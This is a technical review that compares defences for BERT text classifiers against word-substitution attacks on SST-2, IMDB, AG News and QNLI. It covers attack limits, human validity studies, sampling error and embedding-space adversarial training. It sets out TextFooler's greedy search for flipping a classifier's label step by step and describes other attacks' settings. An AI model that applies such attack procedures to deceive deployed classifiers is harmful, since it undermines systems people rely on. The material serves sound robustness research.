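# Comparing adversarial training with other defences for text classifiers on SST-2, IMDB, AG News and QNLI

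## Text classifiers, word-level attacks and the four datasets

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. It may mark a film review as positive or negative, or file a news item under sport or business. A classifier that does well on ordinary text can still give the wrong label after someone misspells a few words or swaps them for near-synonyms. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it but a reader would still give it the original label. They have proposed many defences, which are ways of training or running a classifier to make such errors rarer. The best known is adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately altered inputs.

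### How a pre-trained model becomes a classifier

Most comparisons of defences start from a base model, a language model already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. This is usually BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on books and English Wikipedia by hiding 15% of the word pieces and having the network predict them. The smaller of its two versions has 12 layers and about 110 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

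Fine-tuning turns this model into a classifier. The software splits a text into word pieces, puts a special classification marker in front, and looks up a vector for each piece, its word embedding. The layers then mix these vectors, so that each one comes to depend on the whole text. The final vector at the marker, a list of 768 numbers, serves as a summary of the text. One new layer converts it into a score for each label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the formula as

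p(y | x) = softmax(W h + b)

where x is the text, y a label, h the vector at the marker, and W and b the weights of the new layer. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative" thus become about 95% and 5%. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, including those of the original model, to raise the probability of the correct label on the training texts. Three passes over the data were enough for Devlin and colleagues.

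These probabilities are normalised scores, so predictions given a probability of 95% are not guaranteed to be right 95 times in 100. This matters because most attacks use the probabilities to guide their changes to the text.

BERT is an old model but is still commonly used in tests. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a study of how to detect adversarial texts, uses BERT classifiers, and in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) three attacks each cut BERT's accuracy substantially. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) justify leaving generative models out of such tests on the grounds that Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B classified unaltered texts less accurately than BERT and its relatives in preliminary runs. Both are small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the largest current ones.

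### One attack, step by step

A word-substitution attack is an automatic search that replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake or the search fails. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known version, TextFooler, which is designed for an attacker who cannot look inside the model and can only submit texts and read the probabilities it returns. Each submission is called a query.

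One of their examples is a negative sentence from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

1. Delete each word in turn, submit the shortened sentence, and note how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion alone flips the label, add the rise in the probability of the new label. The result is the word's importance score. Rank the words by it and drop function words such as "the".
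2. Take the most important word and collect near-synonyms for it. Discard those that are a different part of speech or that shift the meaning of the sentence too much.
3. Submit the sentence once with each remaining synonym. If any of them flips the label, keep the one that stays closest to the original meaning and stop.
4. If none does, keep the synonym that leaves the correct label with the lowest probability, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

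In the published result, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully", changes a reader would hardly notice. The classifier, an older recurrent network, then changed its prediction.

*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) reports the classifier's probabilities after each word change. The attack has access to the model's weights and chooses synonyms by a geometric rule, but it still changes one word at a time. In a favourable review of a festival film, the probability of "positive" was initially 96.37%. Replacing "great" with "smashing" lowered it to 50.12%, not quite enough to flip the label. Then replacing "definitely" with "unquestionably" lowered it to 15.88%, and the label flipped.

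The ranking in step 1 accounts for much of the attack's effect. When Jin and colleagues instead chose words at random, changing the same share of them, BERT kept 80.8% accuracy on news items, compared with 12.5% when they used the ranking. This kind of attack therefore depends heavily on probabilities that respond to small changes in the text.

The search uses only automatic measures of similarity to check whether the altered text still deserves its old label. Jin and colleagues asked human judges to label original film-review sentences and 100 altered ones, and the labels agreed in 92% of cases. Some of the remaining 8% may be ordinary disagreement between readers, but in others the swap has probably changed the meaning, so a classifier counted as wrong on such a text may be right.

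### The datasets

Most researchers get two of the four datasets, SST-2 and QNLI, from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled from existing data (*GLUE*, 2018). The sizes below for these two come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023). GLUE releases labels only for the training and validation texts, so researchers commonly test on the validation texts (*EmbBERT*, 2025).

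| Dataset | Task | Labels | Training texts | Texts for testing | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of one sentence from a film review | 2 | 67,349 | 872 (validation) | about 20 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of a full film review | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 | about 208 |
| AG News | Topic of a news item | 4 | 120,000 | 7,600 | about 44 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer this question? | 2 | 104,743 | 5,463 (validation) | 11 (question) and 31 (sentence) |

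The length given for SST-2 and the example sentence about the estranged characters both come from MR, a very similar set of film-review sentences. Like that example, a typical SST-2 sentence expresses one opinion in about a dozen words, and a single adjective often determines whether it is positive or negative. Some studies use a smaller release of SST-2 with 6,920 training sentences.

IMDB reviews are about ten times as long as SST-2 sentences and more mixed in content. In one review labelled negative, a viewer complains of fast-forwarding through the tedious parts, calls the film very ordinary, and is glad to have missed it in the cinema. Meng and Wattenhofer's attack replaced only "tedious" with "wordy", which lowered the classifier's probability for the correct label from 99.42% to 40.21%. The reported average length depends on how the software splits words and whether it cuts off long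 reviews. Jin and colleagues report 215 words, and other studies report up to 268. The median in *RTD-Guard* is 161, so a minority of very long reviews raises the mean.

AG News has four equally common topics: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. Each text consists of a headline and a short description. One item, labelled Science and Technology, begins "Convicted spammer gets nine years in slammer". After the attack changed "slammer" to "jailhouse", the classifier predicted Business instead, and the probability it gave the original topic fell from 99.77% to 8.67%. A court report about junk e-mail could reasonably belong to more than one topic, and this kind of ambiguity is less common with sentiment labels.

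Unlike the other three datasets, QNLI consists of pairs of texts. Wang, Singh and colleagues built it from a question-answering dataset by pairing each question with each sentence of the Wikipedia paragraph that contains its answer. The classifier must decide whether the sentence answers the question. For example, an invented question, "When did the bridge open to traffic?", is answered by "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932, after eight years of work" but not by "The bridge carries eight lanes of traffic". They removed pairs that shared few words, so a classifier cannot rely on overlap alone. BERT receives both texts as one sequence with a separator between them. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, note that attacks on such pairs typically alter only one of the two texts, so that the correct answer stays the same.

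### Four measurements and how they fit together

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a new defence and compared it with ten existing ones under the same conditions. It reported four measures for each defence, and later studies have largely kept these measures.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that it still labels correctly after the attack has tried to alter each one. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an altered version that the classifier mislabels. The query count is the average number of times the attack calls the classifier per text.

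The attack has no work to do on a text that the classifier already gets wrong. A text therefore survives only if the classifier was right at the start and the attack then failed, which gives

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For BERT without any defence on AG News, Li and colleagues report 94.5% clean accuracy and a 79.6% success rate for TextFooler. The formula gives an accuracy under attack of 94.5 × 0.204 = 19.3%, whereas their table has 19.1%. The figures differ slightly because they measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but ran the attack on 1,000 randomly chosen texts. Going by the printed figures, BERT classified about 936 of those 1,000 correctly before the attack, which flipped about 745 and left 191.

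Wang and Lin attack the entire test set, and their results fit the formula to the last digit. They also report a "performance drop rate", the relative fall in accuracy from clean to attacked texts. For a single attack, this is the same as the attack success rate, so it adds no independent evidence.

Any two of the first three figures determine the third, but one alone can mislead. A program that answered "positive" to every IMDB review would be right half the time, yet its attack success rate would be zero because no attack could change its answer. Real cases are less extreme, but the order of two defences can still depend on the figure chosen. On AG News, Li and colleagues found an attack success rate of 58.7% against a defence that masks words at random and 58.9% against one that adds adversarial texts to the training set. Random masking is marginally ahead by that measure, but its clean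 accuracy is 2.7 points lower, and its accuracy under attack is 37.9%, compared with 38.6% for the other defence.

Li and colleagues treat a higher query count as a sign of a stronger defence, because the attacker has to work harder. But the count also grows with the length of the text. In tests by Jin and colleagues against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 357 queries for an AG News item and 1,134 for an IMDB review. The count also tends to rise when attacks fail, since a failed search runs through its whole list of words. Query counts are therefore comparable only on the same dataset and under the same attack, and even then they partly duplicate the information in the success rate.

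Without a defence, BERT does badly under attack on all four datasets. TextFooler lowers its accuracy from 91.5% to 6.6% on SST-2 in Wang and Lin's tests, from 92.1% to 10.3% on IMDB in Li and colleagues' tests, and from 90.6% to 5.3% on QNLI in the figures Yang and colleagues report. The accuracies under attack are far below the 50% that guessing would achieve because TextFooler searches for an error on every text.

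### Choosing a defence

The defences fall into several families. Embedding-space adversarial training shifts the word embeddings during training in the direction that most raises the loss, a measure of the model's error. Adversarial data augmentation adds texts produced by an attack to the training set. Some methods start from a synonym set, a list of allowed replacements for each word, and train the model to give the same label whichever replacements are used. A few of these also provide a proof that no listed swap will change the label. Other methods average the classifier's output over many randomly altered copies of the input. Regularisation methods, such as label smoothing, change the training objective to make the model less confident. Input cleaning tries to undo suspicious changes before the text reaches the classifier.

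Anyone deploying a classifier wants to know which defence to choose, and how much accuracy it will add under attack and lose on ordinary text. Directly comparing published figures does not answer this. Li and colleagues report 10.3% accuracy for undefended BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, while Yang and colleagues give 24.5%, which they took from a 2022 paper, for nominally the same base model, dataset and attack. This 14-point difference is larger than the 8.7 points that adversarial data augmentation gained on IMDB in Li and colleagues' comparison.

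Copying a baseline from an earlier paper is therefore risky, though it may well be common. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports that undefended BERT on IMDB has 92.1% clean accuracy and 10.3% accuracy under TextFooler, the same figures as Li and colleagues. Comparing a new defence with these figures is sound only if the new test allowed the attack the same changes and the same number of queries.

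A useful comparison must test every defence on the same base model and data, against the same attacks with the same limits, and also report clean accuracy. It needs more than one attack, because a defence may resist one and fail against another. Li and colleagues add that the defence must not have access to the attacker's synonym set, which a real attacker would not have to publish. Many earlier studies had not met this condition.

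## Setting the attack: allowed changes, queries and sample size

Two studies that both report accuracy under TextFooler may have run different attacks. Researchers choose where the replacement words come from, how far the altered text may differ from the original, how many queries the attack may use and how many texts to attack. Some of these choices change the reported accuracy by more than the usual gap between two defences.

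### Six attacks and how they search

Six attacks recur in comparisons of defences, and they differ mainly in where they get their replacements. TextFooler takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that lists them for each sense of an English word. BERT-Attack and BAE use pretrained BERT to predict which words would fit at a given position, and try the 48 or 50 most likely. BAE can also insert new words. DeepWordBug tries typos of each word, and TextBugger combines typos with word replacement.

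Studies sometimes change an attack's usual source of replacement words. When choosing their limits, Li and colleagues used word-embedding neighbours for both PWWS and TextBugger, so their PWWS did not use WordNet.

All six attacks search greedily, ranking the words and replacing them one at a time as TextFooler does. The ranking alone takes one query per word (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025, *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*). A greedy search can also miss a combination of swaps that would have worked. Genetic algorithms look for such combinations by keeping a population of altered texts and recombining the most promising ones.

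*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared genetic search with TextFooler's greedy search under identical limits, attacking a BERT classifier for film-review sentences. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and the greedy search on 91.1%, but the genetic search needed 3,226 queries per text, compared with 77 for the greedy search. The papers that introduced the two attacks had suggested that TextFooler was stronger. Morris and colleagues attribute its apparent lead to looser rules, which allowed replacements with a word similarity of 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75.

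*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* presents a newer genetic attack that is hard to judge for the same reason. In its best case, the attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. However, the genetic attack set no minimum similarity and changed nearly twice as many words as BAE, so its better search may explain only part of the difference.

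### Four limits and what they permit

Li and colleagues imposed four limits, for AG News and IMDB only, so that every defence would face the same attack. For a text of average length, the limits work out as follows.

| Limit | AG News, 44 words | IMDB, 208 words |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity to the original | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Replacements tried per word | 50 | 50 |
| Share of words changed | 30%, or 13 words | 10%, or 20 words |
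| Queries (50 × number of words) | 2,200 | 10,400 |

The attack measures how similar an altered text is to the original by turning both into vectors with the Universal Sentence Encoder and comparing them. Li and colleagues took their minimum similarity of 0.84 from TextFooler and describe it as the cosine of the angle between the vectors. According to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), TextFooler's 0.841 is an angular similarity, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.878. Treating the number as a cosine allows angles of up to about 33 degrees instead of 29, so the attack can use slightly less similar texts.

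The choice of texts to compare matters far more. TextFooler compares only a window of seven words on either side of the swap. Hauser and colleagues also found that it checks each new version against the previous version, not the original, so a text can drift a long way in small steps that all pass the test. In their tests on AG News, removing the similarity check raised TextFooler's success rate only from 85.0% to 88.8%, while keeping the threshold but always comparing with the original lowered it to 25.0%. They ran the attacks in TextAttack, a library of published attacks that Li and colleagues also used, so the same drift may have weakened the 0.84 limit in the defence comparison.

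**Replacements per word.** To choose the cap, Li and colleagues ran five attacks on undefended BERT, allowing more and more replacements per word while holding the other settings fixed. Accuracy under attack kept falling, but hardly at all beyond 50, so they set the cap there. This procedure finds the point where the attack is close to full strength, but it does not check whether the candidates are synonyms, and the fiftieth usually isn't one.

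Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the top 30 replacement candidates for words that TextFooler had changed in AG News. On average, only 1.2 of the 30 nearest neighbours were WordNet synonyms in any sense, and another 1.6 were other forms of the same word. BERT's predictions contained fewer than one synonym in 30 and occasionally an antonym. WordNet leaves out many acceptable near-synonyms, but a longer candidate list still adds mostly unrelated words.

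The same procedure capped the share of words changed at 30% for AG News and 10% for IMDB. Many attacks have no such cap and will change every word if necessary. The IMDB cap is lower because the reviews are long, and 30% of a 208-word review would be 62 words. Even at 10%, the attack can change more words in a review than in a news item, and it has many more positions to choose from.

**Queries.** The cap is 50 times the text length because a greedy attack replaces each word at most once and tries at most 50 candidates for it. This cap has little effect on greedy attacks. Ranking 44 words and trying 50 replacements for each of 13 words takes 694 queries, less than a third of the 2,200 allowed. The same calculation gives 1,208 for the IMDB review. The attack can exceed these totals because it also spends queries on words for which no candidate helps, and those do not count as changed. Even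 so, the highest average in Li and colleagues' results, across all defences and attacks, was 662 queries on AG News and 2,372 on IMDB.

The query cap mainly excludes genetic searches. On a 20-word sentence it would allow 1,000 queries, less than a third of what the genetic search needed in the test by Morris and colleagues. The cap is reasonable if the aim is to compare many defences with limited computation, but an attacker allowed more queries would do somewhat better than the results show.

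### Running an attack on its library defaults

Many researchers run each attack as TextAttack supplies it, without setting common limits. Wang and Lin did this with TextFooler and TextBugger. Each attack then follows its designers' rules, which differ widely. The main settings below come from Hauser and colleagues, who ran four attacks on undefended BERT.

| Attack | Replacements per word | Minimum text similarity (cosine) | Other limits | Success rate on AG News |
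|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 | 0.878 | word similarity of at least 0.5 | 85.0% |
| PWWS | all WordNet synonyms | none | none | 65.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 | 0.2 | at most 40% of words | 79.4% |
| BAE | 50 | 0.936 | none | 14.3% |

BERT-Attack and BAE generate replacements in much the same way, but BERT-Attack succeeds more than five times as often. Hauser and colleagues identify the similarity threshold as the main difference between the two attacks. A defence may therefore look strong against BAE and weak against BERT-Attack only because BAE was tested with a stricter threshold.

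The common limits make little difference to TextFooler's success rate against an undefended classifier. On AG News, the rate was 79.6% under the limits of Li and colleagues and 85.0% with the default settings. On IMDB, it was 88.8% under those limits and 85.0% when Morris and colleagues ran the attack with its original settings. The models were trained separately, which could explain either gap.

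The caps should have little effect on undefended models, because most successful attacks on them stay well inside the caps. Belde and colleagues let a greedy attack change as many words as it liked in IMDB reviews. Against DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, it succeeded 99% of the time, and the successful attacks changed 7% of the words and used 425 queries on average. The caps probably matter more against a defended classifier, where the attack has to change more words before the label flips. A ranking of defences therefore should not mix accuracy measured on library defaults with accuracy measured under common limits.

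### Whether readers still give the original label

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label people assign, and their own label check supported the claim about labels. In later studies, readers answered different questions, and their answers were much less favourable to TextFooler.

Morris and colleagues showed people the original and altered texts side by side and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts scored 3.28 on average and those of the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. When people judged whether a computer had altered a single sentence, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The wording of the question matters because people who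 are asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes when most of the words are the same, even if the meaning has changed.

Hauser and colleagues asked about one swap at a time, shown in a fragment of its text. For TextFooler, people on average at least "somewhat agreed" that the meaning survived in only 24% of cases. To get from single swaps to whole texts, they counted a text as valid only if every swap in it was valid:

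share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words, and q is the share of single swaps that people accepted. With q at 0.24, a text with one changed word is valid 24% of the time, one with two changed words 6%, and one with three about 1%. Averaged over the successful attacks, about 4% of TextFooler's texts and 1% of BAE's are valid, so the paper's headline figure is that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

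The formula behind that figure treats the swaps as independent, and a single poor swap among ten makes the whole text invalid. The figure also measures whether the meaning is preserved, but a comparison of classifiers depends on whether the label still holds. Chiang and Lee use the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but in a different sense. "I highly urge it" is bad English and no longer means quite the same, yet a reader would still call the review positive. By their count, which relies on software to identify the sense of each word, 75.4% of PWWS's swaps on AG News were synonyms of the wrong sense and only 20.2% were synonyms of the right one.

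In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people judged over 3,000 original and altered reviews. The altered reviews came from nine attacks, and all of them had fooled a DistilBERT classifier. People correctly labelled 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. Their accuracy on altered reviews differed widely between attacks, which ranked in the same order as in the ratings of single swaps.

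| Attack | Single swaps accepted as keeping the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered texts given the correct label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |
| Unaltered texts | – | 88.8% |

TextFooler's score does not differ significantly from that of unaltered texts, so most of its successes on short reviews are real errors by the classifier. With BAE, people did little better than guessing between two labels. BAE also has the highest similarity threshold of the four attacks, so a high threshold does not guarantee that the altered text keeps its meaning. A word of opposite meaning can fit the sentence just as well and leave the sentence vector almost unchanged. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an earlier evaluation, also found that most attacks fool the classifier but often produce unnatural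 text and do not properly preserve the label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of changed words and whether people gave the correct label, but texts with more changes looked more suspicious and were harder to understand. A cap on changed words may therefore keep texts readable but do little to preserve their labels. The study covered only sentiment, in texts of at most 50 words, so it is weak evidence about full IMDB reviews, news topics or QNLI, which pairs each question with a possible answer sentence.

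Invalid texts distort a comparison of defences. If a swap turns a positive review into a negative one, the evaluation counts a classifier as robust if it still predicts "positive" and as fooled if it correctly predicts "negative". A defence could therefore score higher by making the classifier insensitive to words that should change its prediction.

Stricter limits would remove many of these texts, but the attack would then find far fewer errors. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set new minimum similarities, 0.9 between the original word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered texts (measured with a different encoder), and added a grammar check. Raters then agreed on average that the altered texts kept their meaning, with a score of 4.06 on IMDB. TextFooler's success rate against undefended BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, and from 86.6% to 10.6% on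 film-review sentences.

The word-similarity threshold reduced attack success the most. Without it, success on IMDB rose back to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the text threshold and 15.0% without the grammar check. Li and colleagues' four limits don't include a minimum word similarity, although TextFooler has its own loose minimum of 0.5.

Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds this high also exclude many swaps that people accept. Their milder settings, 0.8 for words and 0.9 for texts, still reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News to 7.5%. Both results suggest that undefended BERT is much less fragile than an accuracy of 10% or 20% under attack implies. Researchers can still use the lenient attacks to compare defences, as long as they do not present the scores as estimates of how often a careful attacker would succeed.

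### How many texts to attack

Because attacks are slow, researchers usually run them on a random sample of the test set. Belde and colleagues describe 1,000 texts as the established practice, and Li and colleagues used the same number. Some studies use fewer. The uncertainty that this adds follows from the standard formula for a proportion:

95% margin = ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy under attack and n the number of texts. At 40% accuracy, 1,000 texts give √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) = 0.0155, and so a margin of about 3 points. With 100 texts it is nearly 10. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts.

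For comparing two defences, the margin on their difference matters more than the margin on each one. If each defence is tested on its own random sample, the margin on the difference is √2 times as large. The table gives both margins for two defences near 40%, using sample sizes common in the literature and the full test sets.

| Texts attacked | Margin for one defence (points) | Margin for a difference (points) |
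|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 | ±13.6 |
| 872 (SST-2 validation set) | ±3.3 | ±4.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | ±4.3 |
| 5,463 (QNLI validation set) | ±1.3 | ±1.8 |
| 7,600 (AG News test set) | ±1.1 | ±1.6 |
| 25,000 (IMDB test set) | ±0.6 | ±0.9 |

In Li and colleagues' results for TextFooler on AG News, the best defence leads the next by 12.9 points, far more than sampling error could explain. The next three are within 1.1 points of one another, and a further four are within 0.8. A sample of 1,000 texts is too small to rank the defences within either group. With 100 texts, even the 12.9-point lead would fall just within the margin of error.

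Attacking the same texts with every defence makes the comparison more precise without requiring more attacks. Suppose that out of 1,000 shared texts, 100 survive only under defence A and 60 only under defence B, while the other 840 have the same outcome under both. A then leads by 4 points. Only the 160 texts with different outcomes add to the uncertainty, which is about ±2.5 points, so A's lead is probably real. With two separate samples, the same 4 points would be inconclusive. Readers can do this calculation only if the study publishes the outcome for each text.

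Wang and Lin argue that attacks should cover the entire test set because a small subset may give an incomplete picture. This takes little computation in their own benchmark, where the test sets are small. Their SST-2 test set has 1,821 sentences, which gives a margin of error of 2.3 points at 40% accuracy, not much better than the usual 1,000 sentences would give. Using the full IMDB test set would improve precision much more, but TextFooler needed 488 queries per review against undefended BERT in Li and colleagues' tests. At that rate, attacking all 25,000 reviews would take about 12 million queries for each combination of defence and attack. A shared sample of a few thousand texts would show whether most of the gaps that matter between defences are real, with far fewer queries.

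A larger sample does not reduce the variation between training runs. Morris and colleagues trained five models on each version of a film-review dataset and found that accuracy under attack varied considerably with the random starting point and between passes over the data. A study that trains each defence only once can therefore misjudge the method, even if it measures that one model precisely.

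## Adversarial training on word embeddings

TextFooler needs hundreds of queries to alter one text, so attacking every training text on every pass over the data would be very slow. Embedding-space adversarial training avoids this search by shifting the word embeddings of each training text. Most researchers who adapted the method from image recognition wanted higher clean accuracy. Li and colleagues later found that it also protects against word-substitution attacks if the shifts are large enough.

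### The objective and one training step

For a text of n word pieces, the embeddings form a table X with n rows of 768 numbers each. A shift δ is a table of the same size that the training procedure adds to X. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, give the standard objective as

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, f for the classifier, y for the correct label, L for the loss and E for the average over the training texts. The norm ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared numbers in δ, and ε is the largest norm allowed. The inner maximum is the worst loss that any allowed shift can cause. The outer minimum asks for weights that keep this worst loss low. With ε at zero, the objective is that of ordinary fine-tuning.

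Neither part has an exact solution for a network of this size, so training alternates between approximate solutions to the two. Each batch of texts goes through the following steps.

1. Fill δ with random numbers between −s and s, and divide them by the square root of how many there are. The starting norm is then at most s for a text of any length.
2. Run the classifier on X + δ, compute the loss, and trace it back through the network to get the gradient g, the direction in δ along which the loss rises fastest.
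3. Divide g by its own norm, multiply it by a fixed step size a, and add the result to δ. Every step thus has length a, however steep the loss is.
4. If the norm of δ now exceeds ε, scale δ back to ε. With a limit of 0.2, a shift of norm 0.25 shrinks to 80% of its size and keeps its direction. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K of them.
6. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the shifted embeddings, then go on to the next batch.

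The finished classifier receives ordinary text without any shift, so it runs as fast as an undefended one.

The limit applies to the whole text. If a shift of norm 0.2 were spread evenly over the 44 words of an average AG News item, each word would move by 0.2/√44, or 0.03. In an IMDB review of 208 words, each would move by 0.014. Real shifts are uneven because the loss is more sensitive to some words than to others, but the limit still allows less movement per word in a long text.

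### Why the search runs on embeddings

A gradient shows which small change in a set of numbers raises the loss, but no small change leads from "great" towards "smashing", so a search over words has to try whole replacements. With 50 candidates for each of 13 words, there are about 10²² ways to replace all 13. Zhu and colleagues add that being sure a swap preserves the label requires asking human readers. Embeddings are numbers, so adversarial training can use the gradient to change them. It also needs no synonym set, so the defender does not have to guess which replacements an attacker will use.

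The drawback is that a shifted embedding may not match any word. BERT's vocabulary occupies about 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional space, and a gradient step will almost always end between them. The classifier therefore trains on inputs that no attacker could submit as text. Wang and Lin note that researchers often blame this mismatch for the limited success of these methods.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe their embedding-based adversary as "strictly stronger" than one restricted to text, because it can make changes that no text can produce. This is true only if the limit on the size of the perturbation is large enough to include the embeddings of the replacement words. If an attack changes k words, and each replacement lies at distance r from the original, the shift for the whole text has norm r√k, so covering four swaps takes a limit twice as large as covering one. A limit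 smaller than r covers no swaps. Training may still help in that case, because a loss that rises slowly near the original text may also rise less at greater distances, but this is not guaranteed.

Zhu and colleagues measured FreeLB's robustness only among embeddings, not against attacks on text. They used a 2,000-step search to find the largest rise in loss near texts that every model classified correctly. On a dataset about whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise was 0.0006 for an ordinary RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT), 0.0128 after training with PGD, the basic procedure above, and 0.0001 after FreeLB. PGD therefore made the model more sensitive on this dataset than it was with no defence. Their main result was an improvement in clean performance, with FreeLB raising BERT's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4.

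### What each variant changes

PGD, short for projected gradient descent, updates the weights using only the final shift. The earlier steps serve only to find it.

FreeLB also uses the earlier steps. Tracing the loss back to the embeddings gives the gradient for the weights too, with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients over all K steps and then updates the weights once. In effect, the classifier trains on K versions of each text, from the random start through increasingly harmful shifts. Zhu and colleagues also hold dropout fixed during the K steps. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and if the selection changed at every step, each gradient would come from a slightly different network. Keeping it fixed raised accuracy on a small inference dataset from 87.1% to 88.1%.

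Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, changed the starting point and the way the limit works. PGD and FreeLB draw a new random start for every batch, although a word such as "tedious" may need much the same shift in every review. TAVAT stores a shift for each word piece in the vocabulary, starts from it whenever the piece occurs, and saves the new value afterwards. It also multiplies each piece's shift by

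‖η_i‖ / max_j ‖η_j‖

where η_i is the shift of piece i. The piece with the largest shift has a factor of 1, and one with a tenth of that shift has a factor of 0.1, so the total concentrates on the words that affect the loss most. TAVAT adds these shifts to a shift of the whole text like FreeLB's. On the same inference dataset, this time with BERT, accuracy was 70.0% with neither change, 72.5% with stored starts, 73.0% with scaling and 74.0% with both.

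Li and Qiu tested one attack, TextFooler on IMDB, and report that TAVAT raised accuracy under attack from 13.6% to 15.8%. The gain is small, and the evidence for it is weak. Their query count for undefended BERT, 1,134, is the same as in the original TextFooler paper, so they may have copied the baseline from there. They also report TAVAT's clean accuracy as 98.9% in this test but 95.7% elsewhere in the paper.

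Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, added two terms to the training objective, both based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The classifier maximises

I(Y; T) − nβ Σ I(X_i; T_i) + α Σ I(T_k; Z)

where Y is the label, X_i is a word, T_i is its embedding, T is all the embeddings together, Z is the summary vector at the classification marker, and α and β are adjustable weights. Ordinary training already increases I(Y; T), the information that the embeddings carry about the label. The term with β penalises embeddings for recording more about the exact word than the task needs, which should make an exchange of near-synonyms matter less. The term with α ties the summary vector to a selected group of "anchor" words.

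InfoBERT chooses the anchors by computing the gradient once and ranking the words by the size of each word's gradient. Words with very large gradients are easy targets for an attack, and those with very small ones are mostly function words and punctuation. InfoBERT excludes both groups, keeping, for example, the words between the 50th and 80th percentiles. It does not require training on shifted embeddings, but Wang and colleagues also combined it with FreeLB.

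InfoBERT was tested on question answering and natural language inference. One inference test used texts that TextFooler had altered to fool an undefended large BERT, so that model scored 0%. InfoBERT alone reached 36.7%, FreeLB 46.6% and the combination 50.8%. Because these texts were fixed in advance, a new attack on each defended model would probably find more errors. Comparisons on AG News and IMDB use such attacks.

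When Li and colleagues ran TextFooler afresh on AG News, accuracy under attack was 31.6% for FreeLB, 31.0% for TAVAT and 31.8% for InfoBERT, compared with 24.8% for PGD and 19.1% without a defence. With 1,000 test texts, the differences among the first three are well within sampling error, so TAVAT's token-level shifts and InfoBERT's information terms added no measurable benefit over FreeLB in that test.

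### How far the shifts can reach

FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' modification of FreeLB. It leaves out the projection and takes more steps, so that the shifts can grow larger. The number and size of the steps still limit them. A normalised gradient has length 1, and one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two combined, so

‖δ_{t+1}‖ = ‖δ_t + a·g/‖g‖‖ ≤ ‖δ_t‖ + a

From a start at zero, the norm is at most a after one step, at most 2a after two, and

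‖δ_t‖ ≤ t·a

after t steps. It reaches this maximum only if every step points the same way. No single word's embedding can move further than the whole text does, so the bound also holds for each embedding. A random start of norm s or less raises the maximum to s + t·a.

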